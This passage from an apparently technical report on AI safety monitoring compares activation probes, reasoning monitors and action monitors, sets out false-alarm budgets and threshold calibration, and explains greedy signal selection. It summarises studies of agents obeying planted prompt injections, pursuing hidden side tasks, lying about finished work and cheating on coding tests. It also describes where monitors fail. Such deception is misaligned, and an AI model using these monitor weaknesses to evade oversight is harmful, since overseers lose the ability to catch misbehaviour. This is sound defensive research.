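They applied the method to parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Probes that read only layer 1 beat probes that read only plain word vectors by 0.20 bits, while layer 2's advantage was only 0.16. When the probes could read the word vectors as well, layer 1 added 0.22 bits and layer 2 added 0.20. Layer 2 had looked much worse mainly because it had lost information that the word vectors already supplied. An operator who already reads the text should likewise compare text alone with text plus a layer, rather than text alone with the layer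 alone.

### Ranking well and raising useful alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

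where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figure has no threshold in it and averages over all possible false-positive rates, including many that no operator could afford.

Suppose that 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.92. The monitor can catch all the harmful cases if the operator accepts eight false alarms, but it catches no harmful cases if the operator can accept only five, because the threshold then has to sit among the top 8 scores.

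Real monitors also differ in this way, though less starkly. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe built by Alfano and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.962, higher than that of three language-model monitors. When AUROC was calculated only over false-positive rates below 10%, all three scored higher than the probe, with 0.877 to 0.893 against its 0.867. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

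### False alarms as a budget

Every signal that can raise an alarm on its own uses up part of the operator's allowance of false alarms. If one check stays silent on a harmless case with probability $1-p$, then $n$ independent checks all stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Ten independent signals, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together raise false alarms on about 40% of harmless cases. To keep the total at 5%, each would need a rate of about 0.5%.

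Adding a signal can reduce recall when monitors share a fixed false-positive budget. Suppose a text monitor catches 70% of misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60% at 0.5%. The operator adds a log monitor that catches 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and gives each monitor half of a 1% false-positive budget. Together they catch at most 65%, compared with 70% for the text monitor alone. One monitor trained on both signals could avoid this loss by ignoring the log when it doesn't help, although with few examples it might fit noise instead.

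When probes use little compute, a monitoring system can reach its limit on false alarms well before its limit on compute. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 probes running beside one language model. If each probe had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, 63% of harmless cases would trigger at least one alarm.

The operator also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. The most cautious choice is the highest score among $m$ harmless cases, with an alarm only above it. Let $t^*$ be the score that 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all $m$ cases score below $t^*$, and for independent cases the probability of that is $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the operator needs

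$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

or 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for 1%, and 1,497 for the 0.2% limit of a team that can read 200 of 100,000 harmless traces. These are bare minimums, and they say nothing about how much misbehaviour the monitor will catch. With more cases the operator can safely choose a lower threshold. Gao's rule, which generalises this argument, allows the second-highest of 100 scores for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for 10%.

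Certifying each signal separately quickly becomes impractical. If 1,000 probes split a 1% false-alarm allowance equally, each may raise false alarms on only 0.001% of harmless cases, and certifying just one probe would take nearly 300,000 such cases. Certifying the whole system is easier. Alfano and colleagues first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies, then moved both together until at most 5% of harmless validation traces triggered any alarm.

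The guarantee holds only if the harmless cases resemble those the monitor will be used on. With the same thresholds, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless traces in the main test but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. This difference favoured the operator because it meant fewer false alarms, but it could as easily have meant more.

### Gao's four tests

Gao tested how well activation monitors work with thresholds set this way. Each test compared a text-based monitor, a probe, and a combination of the two. The table gives the results for the combination, with the text-based monitor's recall in brackets.

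| Test | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (38%) | 74% (67%) |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% (61%) | 78% (74%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool result | 0.799 | 3% (5%) | 58% (58%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

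On Models Under Pressure and LASR, activations clearly helped at the 5% limit, even though the text contained the same information in Shannon's sense. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the advantage remained when Gao removed them. Neither combination met Gao's standard of 80% recall at both limits. On ST-WebAgentBench, the AUROC looked respectable, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, and even a 10% limit requires 29.

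The starkest result came from AgentDojo, where the agent attempted each case up to ten times. In 38 cases, at least one attempt carried out the planted instruction. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. The threshold depended on the most suspicious safe attempt in each calibration case, while the AUROC compared typical safe attempts with typical unsafe ones. With only 38 cases, catching none is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%.

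The main probe, which read only the last token, did little better at the 5% limit, catching two cases. At the 10% limit it caught 20, but raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with a safe attempt. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. Coverage was also poor, because everything the monitors caught at the 5% limit came from one group of tasks, set in a simulated Slack workspace.

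The AgentDojo results depend on what counts as a case. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. Gao describes the ten-attempt version as a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so it doesn't predict how a monitor would do when an agent tries once. Gao planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and treats 38 as too few for a firm conclusion about this test.

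In another experiment on LASR, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

Recall at an acceptable false-positive rate is the closest of the four definitions to what most operators want, but it is noisy when there are few examples of misbehaviour. With 38 unsafe cases, each case changes recall by 2.6 percentage points, so an operator who used it to compare hundreds of sets would partly be choosing by luck. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist sets by usable information, which uses the score in every case, and then compare the shortlisted sets by recall on new cases.

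## What experiments show about which signals are informative

An operator setting up a monitor rarely has enough labelled examples of misbehaviour to estimate $f(S)$ from scratch, so they have to base their first guesses on published experiments. Most of these experiments compare single signals, and fewer measure what each signal adds to the others.

### How many layers to read

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether reading more layers improves a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. Their all-layer probe joins a token's activations from every layer into one long vector. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which human testers, none of whom had contributed training data, tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that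 read fewer layers consistently let through more. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Developers more commonly read one layer, which they choose with a sweep. They train a simple probe at each layer and keep the layer whose probe does best in cross-validation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) swept the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes conversations and layer 19 for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false belief. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sweeps to choose layers for detecting harmful replies while a model was still writing them. It chose layer 14 in the same Llama model, layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 34 in InternLM3-8B.

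Four targets on one model thus led to four different layers. The choice of layer also transfers poorly between models. To detect high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer 63% of the way through an 8-billion-parameter model, while McKenzie and colleagues, using the same training data, chose one 39% of the way through a 70-billion-parameter model.

A monitor may work nearly as well on a layer other than the best one, however. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996. When Garg and colleagues repeated their sweeps of Qwen and Llama with longer texts and new random seeds, the layers they had chosen were within 0.25 percentage points of the best accuracy. An operator who can capture only one layer for several monitors could probably find one that works acceptably for all of them.

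A sweep estimates $f(\{s\})$, the value of each layer $s$ alone. If ten layers do equally well, the sweep doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes or different ones. A flat sweep is therefore compatible with the gains that Cunningham and colleagues found from reading every layer.

Sweeps also use data that resembles the training data. When Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on unfamiliar conversations, the best AUROC for high stakes fell from 0.996 to 0.774. For deception it fell from 1.000 to 0.706 on one of two new datasets. These drops are much larger than the differences between neighbouring layers, and a sweep on the training data can't show which layer's AUROC would have dropped least. The choice of tokens also affected the results. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, probes that read every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774, while those that read only the last token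 scored about 0.69. For sycophancy the last token worked best, because the model's replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word.

How a probe combines layers may also matter. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested four probe designs that read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of a model's depth. Two designs average the scores of separate probes for each layer, and two read the layers jointly. In tests of sabotage by agents running on Kimi K3, the joint designs had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.89 and 0.94 for the averaging designs. On the other large models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. The joint designs also read more tokens, so reading the layers jointly may not explain their whole advantage on Kimi K3.

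Checking more layers did not help in an August 2026 study of a different problem. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests a check for whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. The check measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in one layer's activations and passes the model if the gap exceeds 3.5 standard deviations. It passed two altered models that complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests. Messenger then scanned every layer from 20% to 90% of the models' depth. In one altered model, the gap stayed above 4 standard deviations throughout. In the other, it fell below 3.5 at two of 30 layers, but it also fell below 3.5 in the unaltered original.

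A different measurement on the same activations detected the second model, because the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had shifted away from the original model's. This measurement also missed the first model. Messenger examined whole models rather than conversations and tested layers one at a time rather than combining them, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from an all-layer probe. It suggests trying a different measurement before monitoring more layers when the current measurement misses something.

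### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of reasoning with actions. It tests the same monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, on three views of an agent: the written reasoning alone, the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), and everything together. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), counts 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which fall into three kinds.

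Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that experts say have only a few possible routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find evidence that the model took one of those routes. Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result shows what the model did. For example, if the model's code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated.

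Intervention tests need an unusual measure of recall, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to it. The hint must then explain at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the cases where the model picks the hinted option. A monitor gets a perfect recall score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of those cases.

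The final score multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the true-positive rate, or recall, and TNR is the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. Process tests have no sound way to define a negative case, so their score is just recall.

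Averaged over the whole suite, monitors that read only actions got scores that Guan and colleagues call middling. Monitors that read only the reasoning did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those that read everything did best. When the weaker model o4-mini was the monitor, giving it more computing time helped more if it could read the agent's reasoning. How useful the reasoning is as a signal therefore depends partly on how much computing time the operator gives the monitor.

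This average probably overstates what the reasoning adds when an operator wants to catch harmful actions. Two of the three kinds of test concern how the model arrived at its answer, and its actions may leave little trace of that. The score also differs from recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A monitor with 90% recall and 30% false positives scores 0.63, the same as one with 63% recall and no false positives, but few operators could tolerate the first monitor's false positives. In most of the outcome-property tests, false positives were the main reason for lower scores, and Guan and colleagues had not set thresholds to limit them.

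The reasoning is also less useful when misbehaviour takes little thought. In one group of tests, the agent's tools were broken or essential information was missing, and some agents lied about having finished. The monitors missed some of these lies because the agents could tell them without reasoning about them first. The usefulness of reasoning and actions also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores of any tested model when the monitor read only its reasoning, but relatively high ones when the monitor read only its actions.

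*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same ranking in models that run text through the same layers several times before writing each token. Monitoring actions alone worked much less well than monitoring the reasoning or everything. On some tasks, it worked even less well when the models used more loops. In examples chosen to illustrate this, the final answers became shorter or left out explanations.

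Monitoring activations could help an operator who can't read the reasoning, or who expects it to become less informative in future models. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a hidden side task and compared probes with language-model monitors that read everything except the reasoning and the system prompt. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores when the reply was "Yes" and when it was "No". In the first set of 700 runs, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor had 97.7%. In a second set of 3,140 runs, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

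Although these gaps look negligible, at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3 did. The thresholds came from the test data, which inflates every monitor's results. The comparison also left out monitors that read the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much a probe would add to one.

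In other tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the visible text could not show whether a model was lying, because the same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another. They used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and added one of their own. For one pair of models, a probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 99.5%. Of eight such models, five had probe AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%, and the lowest was 63%. A simpler signal, the model's relative probability of admitting or denying the lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. An operator who can obtain token probabilities but not activations could consider this signal.

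### What the monitor judges

Two monitors given the same text can differ greatly in value because they assess different things about it. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 traces. The table shows four of them, all running on the model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In each cell, the first figure is for misuse spread over several requests and the second is for malicious instructions inside tool results. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The last column gives the share of harmful traces in which the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the harm was complete.

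| Monitor reads | Monitor judges | AUROC | Recall | First alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | Agent's action | 0.90 / 0.92 | 78% / 82% | 33% / 62% |
| Whole trace so far | Intent of the tasks | 0.96 / 0.52 | 96% / no usable threshold | 17% / no usable threshold |
| Whole trace so far | Agent's action | 0.95 / 0.99 | 94% / 99.7% | 43% / 95% |
| Passages copied from the trace | Agent's action | 0.95 / 0.99 | 93% / 99.5% | 50% / 90% |

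The first and third monitors both judge the agent's action, but the third also reads the earlier messages. That context raises recall by 16 percentage points for one threat and 18 for the other. Published figures for the gain from added context are rare, and an operator can weigh these directly against the extra tokens.

The second and third monitors read the same trace. On malicious instructions inside tool results, the one that judges the intent of the tasks does barely better than guessing, and even its strictest usable threshold would flag 63% of harmless traces. This is partly because the harmless traces in the test also contain malicious instructions, which the agent ignores as it finishes the user's work. A monitor that looks for malicious content finds it in both harmful and harmless traces, so it needs to check whether the agent followed the instructions. The list of candidates should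 therefore record what each monitor checks for, along with its signal, view and cadence.

All the monitors were poor at locating the start of harm when the misuse was spread over several requests. Those that judged the agent's action placed their first alarm inside the window in only 33% to 50% of those traces, even though they flagged most of them. Nearly all the failures were early alarms, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Counting alarms up to four messages early as correct raised the share by 14 to 27 percentage points, while setting Gemma's thresholds on separate data lowered it by about 12 points on average.

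An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it may interrupt an agent that was about to refuse. Pramod and colleagues created versions of the traces in which the agent refuses at the point where it originally made its first harmful commitment. On most models, monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these versions, compared with the allowed 10%, so they were evidently responding partly to the request.

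The timing results depend on uncertain labels. Language models marked where harm began, and in a check on 40 traces, two of them chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Some alarms counted as early may have been on time. A single Gemma model also completed every trace and simulated every tool result, although Pramod and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with monitors from other model families.

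### Whether monitors miss the same cases

A second monitor is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. The same algebra works for two monitors that miss the same misbehaviour:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

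Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of misbehaviour that the first and second monitors miss, respectively, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the share both monitors would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the effect of the correlation.

Suppose an operator has a monitor that misses 20% of misbehaviour and is considering two candidates for a second. The first candidate also misses 20%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the existing monitor's. The second misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1. If the operator adds the first candidate, 16.8% of misbehaviour would get past both monitors. With the second, only 7.8% would, so the second is the better addition even though it misses more on its own.

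Cunningham and colleagues found a difference of this kind between probes and text classifiers. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two monitors rank the same cases. With $n$ cases and no ties, it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. On recorded attacks, the correlation between the probe and a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower than the correlation between that classifier and a text classifier about a third of its size.

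Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the larger one gave only a modest improvement and used more compute. Part of the probe's advantage may come from its accuracy, because it also beat the smaller classifier when each was used alone. The correlation also covers all the attacks, while the choice of signals depends mostly on the low-scoring attacks that a monitor would miss.

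Reading activations instead of text doesn't guarantee that monitors will make independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict either from its text output or with a probe. After they adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted equally many claims, two models' text outputs both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two models' probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part of the rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

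Pairing probes on models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. So a candidate's overlap with the existing monitor matters more than its accuracy only when the candidates' overlaps differ enough. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes and text classifiers with text classifiers, so their results don't show whether a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors.

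*Confidently Wrong* (2026) offers some evidence that probes can fill gaps left by output signals, although it concerns wrong answers to financial questions rather than misbehaviour. When a model gave the same answer eight times in a row, the best single output signal had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63 for detecting errors, and a linear probe had 0.68 to 0.77. In one test where reviewers could check 20% of all answers, the probe led them to 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for a trained combination of output signals.

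When either of two monitors can raise an alarm, the total number of false alarms is lowest if both flag the same harmless cases. The ideal second monitor therefore catches misbehaviour that the first misses, while raising the same false alarms. Because the total depends on this overlap, an operator should compare pairs of monitors at the same combined false-positive rate.

None of these experiments included a network log, so an operator who has one will need to measure its value directly. Ten candidate monitors form 45 pairs, but each monitor has to score the labelled cases only once, because the operator can count shared misses from the saved scores. An operator can detect heavy overlap even with a small set of harmful cases. If two monitors each miss 20% of 40 such cases, a correlation of 0.8 between their errors would produce about seven shared misses on average, compared with fewer than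 two if the errors were independent. Smaller differences in overlap would be hard to tell from chance with so few cases.

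## Choosing a fixed set of signals

Ten signals form 45 pairs but 1,023 sets, and twenty signals form more than a million sets. An operator can avoid trying them all if the signals have diminishing returns, meaning that a signal adds no more value to a set than to any smaller set contained in it. The operator can then add signals one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value, and the value of the resulting set will be at least a known fraction of the best possible.

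### Diminishing returns

A value function $f$ is monotone if adding signals never lowers it, so that $f(S) \le f(T)$ whenever $S$ is contained in $T$. It is submodular if, for every such pair of sets and every signal $s$ outside $T$,

$$f(S\cup\{s\}) - f(S) \ \ge\ f(T\cup\{s\}) - f(T).$$

Each side is a gain, the amount by which $s$ raises the value of the set it joins.

Weighted detection has both properties. Suppose that misbehaviour comes in several kinds, that kind $j$ has weight $w_j$, and that signal $i$ catches a share $p_{ij}$ of it. If the signals' misses are independent within each kind, the signals in $S$ all miss a share $\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_{ij})$ of kind $j$, and the value of the set is

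$$f(S) = \sum_j w_j\Big(1-\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_{ij})\Big).$$

Adding signal $s$ raises this by

$$\sum_j w_j\, p_{sj} \prod_{i\in S}(1-p_{ij}).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so $f$ is monotone. Adding a signal to $S$ multiplies the product by a number between 0 and 1, so the gain from $s$ cannot grow, and $f$ is submodular. Intuitively, a new signal helps only by catching what the signals already in $S$ miss, and they miss less as $S$ grows.

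Take an operator with five candidate signals who gives equal weight to three kinds of misbehaviour. The detection rates and costs are invented.

| Signal | Harmful requests | Deception | Data theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mid-layer probe | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B: late-layer probe | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C: action reader | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| D: reasoning reader | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 |
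| E: network rule | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |

According to the formula, A and B together catch $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 84\%$ of harmful requests. That estimate is probably too high for two probes on the same model, because they may well miss the same cases. If their misses had a correlation of 0.8, about 35% of harmful requests would get past both probes, and together they would catch only about 65%.

An operator with labelled cases can drop the independence assumption by using weighted coverage and treating each case as its own kind. This function measures the overlap that actually occurred, and it is still monotone and submodular.

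Both versions assume that each signal has a fixed alarm threshold, so the false-positive rate of the whole set is at most the sum of the signals' individual rates. If review time is scarcer than compute, an operator could therefore count those rates against the budget.

### Greedy selection and the 63% guarantee

If all signals cost the same and the operator can afford $k$ of them, greedy selection works as follows:

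1. Start with the empty set.
2. Calculate the gain of every remaining signal, given the signals already chosen.
3. Add the signal with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has $k$ signals.

Choosing five signals this way from 80 layers and six other streams takes 420 gain calculations, while checking every possible set of five would mean evaluating about 35 million.

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that the greedy set always has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of $k$ signals, provided that $f$ is monotone and submodular and the empty set has no value. Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on approximate optimization of submodular functions*, sets out a short version of the proof. Let $S^*$ be the best set and $S_l$ the greedy set after $l$ steps. Then

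$$f(S^*) \le f(S^*\cup S_l) \le f(S_l) + \sum_{s\in S^*}\big[f(S_l\cup\{s\}) - f(S_l)\big] \le f(S_l) + k\big[f(S_{l+1}) - f(S_l)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because $f$ is monotone. The second holds because adding the members of $S^*$ to $S_l$ one after another can't gain more than the sum of their separate gains. The third holds because the next greedy step adds the signal with the largest gain, so none of the $k$ signals in $S^*$ has a larger one.

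Write $\delta_l = f(S^*) - f(S_l)$ for the remaining gap. The inequality becomes $\delta_l \le k(\delta_l - \delta_{l+1})$, so every step closes at least a fraction $1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps,

$$\delta_k \le \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k f(S^*) \le \frac{1}{e} f(S^*),$$

which leaves the greedy set with at least $1-1/e$ of the best value.

The middle expression gives a slightly better guarantee for small sets, of 75% for two signals and 67% for five. Greedy selection can do as badly as this guarantee allows. Suppose there are four equally weighted kinds of misbehaviour and the operator can monitor two signals. Signal X catches all of kinds 1 and 2, Y catches all of kinds 3 and 4, and Z catches all of kinds 1 and 3. All three have the same gain at first, so greedy selection may start with Z. The second signal can then add only one more kind, so the set covers three of the four kinds, while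 X and Y would have covered them all.

The same argument applies when an operator can monitor a few extra signals. After ten greedy steps, the gap to the value of the best five signals is at most $(1-1/5)^{10}$, or 11%, of that value, so the ten chosen signals are worth at least 89% as much as the best five.

No practical algorithm can improve on 63% in every case. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) proves a limit for the problem of choosing $k$ sets that together cover as many points as possible. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size can guarantee more than $1-1/e+\varepsilon$ of the optimum, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. This problem is the special case of weighted detection where every detection rate is 0 or 1 and all weights are equal, so the limit applies to weighted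 detection too. The limit is for worst cases, and an operator's own problem may be much easier.

When $k$ is small, the operator can get a better guarantee by using more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, try every starting set of $q$ signals and complete each one greedily. For five signals, the guarantee rises from 67% with no starting set to 75% with one starting signal and 82% with two. They prove that no algorithm limited to the same order of computation can guarantee more.

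### When signals have different costs

When signals have different costs, the natural method is to keep adding the affordable signal with the largest gain per unit of cost. Used alone, this method can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 10 units, a simple rule costs 0.1 and catches 1% of misbehaviour, and a reasoning reader costs 10 and catches 90%. The simple rule catches 10% per unit and the reader 9%, so the operator buys the rule first and can no longer afford the reader. The operator then catches 1% of misbehaviour instead of 90%, and with more extreme numbers the ratio between the two results can be arbitrarily bad.

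In the five-signal example, the rule works well at a budget of 8. The table gives the gain per unit of cost at each step.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Added | Value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.100 | B | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.157 | – | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.090 | A | 0.490 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.075 | 0.051 | 0.081 | E | 0.652 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.046 | too expensive | – | C | 0.837 |

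The final value of 0.837 means that the set catches 83.7% of misbehaviour, averaged over the three kinds, which is the most that any set within the budget can catch.

At a budget of 7, the first three steps are the same, but only 3 units remain and C costs 4. Selection stops at B, A and E with a value of 0.652, although A, B and C cost only 6 units and reach 0.788. Choosing the cheap network rule (E) leaves too little budget for the action reader (C), which catches more data theft and much else. The 3 unspent units are a warning sign. Choosing by gain alone, without dividing by cost, would start with D and reach 0.723. At a budget of 8, however, that rule would reach only 0.796, so neither rule is always better.

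The usual fix is to compare the result with the best single signal and keep whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half of 63% of the best possible value. If the operator could add the first signal that exceeds the budget, the enlarged set would have at least 63% of the best value. Because of diminishing returns, the enlarged set is worth no more than the signals chosen before it plus that last signal alone, so one of the two must have at least half of the enlarged set's value.

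It took decades to find out how good the repaired rule is. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) raised the guarantee from 0.357 to 0.405. *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Feldman and Nutov, 2020) raised it to 0.427 and showed that it can't exceed 0.462. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) reports that the exact figure lies between 0.427 and 0.42945.

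The repair doesn't help at a budget of 7, because the best single signal, D, is worth only 0.567. A variant called Greedy⁺ goes back to every intermediate set, tries adding each single signal that would have fitted, and keeps the best set it finds. Here, the set after the second step was B and A, and adding C gives 0.788, the optimum. This takes hardly any extra computation, because greedy selection already calculates most of those gains.

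Stronger guarantees again require trying different starting sets. The table shows Feldman and Nutov's reported results and the outcomes for the five signals. Running time is measured in evaluations of $f$, and $n$ is the number of candidates.

| Method | Guaranteed share of optimum | Running time grows as | Value at budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per cost alone | none | $n^2$ | 0.652 |
| Same, or best single signal | 0.427 | $n^2$ | 0.652 |
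| Greedy⁺ | 0.5 | $n^2$ | 0.788 |
| Every starting signal, then Greedy⁺ | 0.617 | $n^3$ | 0.788 |
| Every starting pair, then gain per cost | 0.632 | $n^4$ | 0.788 |
| Every starting triple, then gain per cost | 0.632 | $n^5$ | 0.788 |

Until 2020, the practical way to guarantee the full 63% was to try every starting triple. With 86 candidates there are 102,340 triples but only 3,655 pairs, so starting from two signals instead of three greatly reduces the computation. Another method comes close to 63% in a time that grows barely faster than $n$, but Feldman and Nutov note that its constant factor is about $10^{10{,}000}$ for a guarantee ten percentage points lower. Greedy⁺ is probably the sensible default for most operators, with single starting signals added if evaluating $f$ takes little compute.

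All these guarantees assume that there is a single budget and that a set's cost is the sum of its signals' costs. When probes share a captured layer, the operator can meet the second assumption by listing them as bundles, and the value function remains submodular. If the list includes every combination of probes on a layer, the operator doesn't have to enforce the limit of one bundle per layer. Two bundles from the same layer would count the capture cost twice, so the best set never needs both. Listing every combination of five probes takes 31 bundles.

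### Calculating fewer gains

Evaluating $f$ may require training and testing a combined monitor, so even a few thousand evaluations can be too many. Lazy evaluation avoids most of them without changing the result. Because gains only shrink as the set grows, a gain calculated in an earlier round is an upper limit on the current one. The operator keeps the candidates sorted by their latest known gain per unit of cost and recalculates only the top one. If it stays at the top, no other candidate can beat it. Otherwise the operator moves it to its new place and recalculates the next one.

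In the second round of the five-signal example, A tops the list with an old figure of 0.300. Its new figure of 0.157 still exceeds C's old 0.125, so the operator can add A after one calculation instead of four. In the third round, the operator saves no calculations. C falls from 0.125 to 0.075 and E from 0.100 to 0.081. Both new figures are below D's old 0.094, so the operator has to recalculate D as well before choosing E.

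For very long lists, Alexanderian describes stochastic greedy selection, which looks at a random sample of the remaining candidates in each round. When choosing $k$ of $n$ candidates with equal costs, a sample of $(n/k)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ candidates guarantees $1-1/e-\varepsilon$ of the optimum on average, though a single run may do worse than the average. An operator choosing 50 of 1,000 candidates with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would calculate 93 gains per round, or 4,650 in total, compared with 48,775 for ordinary greedy selection.

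### Certifying a particular set

The 43% and 63% guarantees have to hold even in the worst case. Once the operator has chosen a set $S$, the gains of the signals left out usually give a much better guarantee for that set. If all signals cost the same, the best set of $k$ signals can't be worth more than $f(S)$ plus the $k$ largest remaining gains, a fact already used in the proof of the 63% guarantee. To get the bound for unequal costs, the operator sorts the remaining signals by gain per unit of cost and adds their gains to $f(S)$ until those signals would use up the whole budget again, counting only part of the last signal if necessary.

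At a budget of 8, the chosen set includes every signal except D. Adding D would increase the set's value by 0.106, so the optimum is at most $0.837 + 0.106 = 0.943$. The chosen set therefore has at least 89% of the best possible value. The bound is loose here because 0.943 is the value of all five signals together, which would require 14 units.

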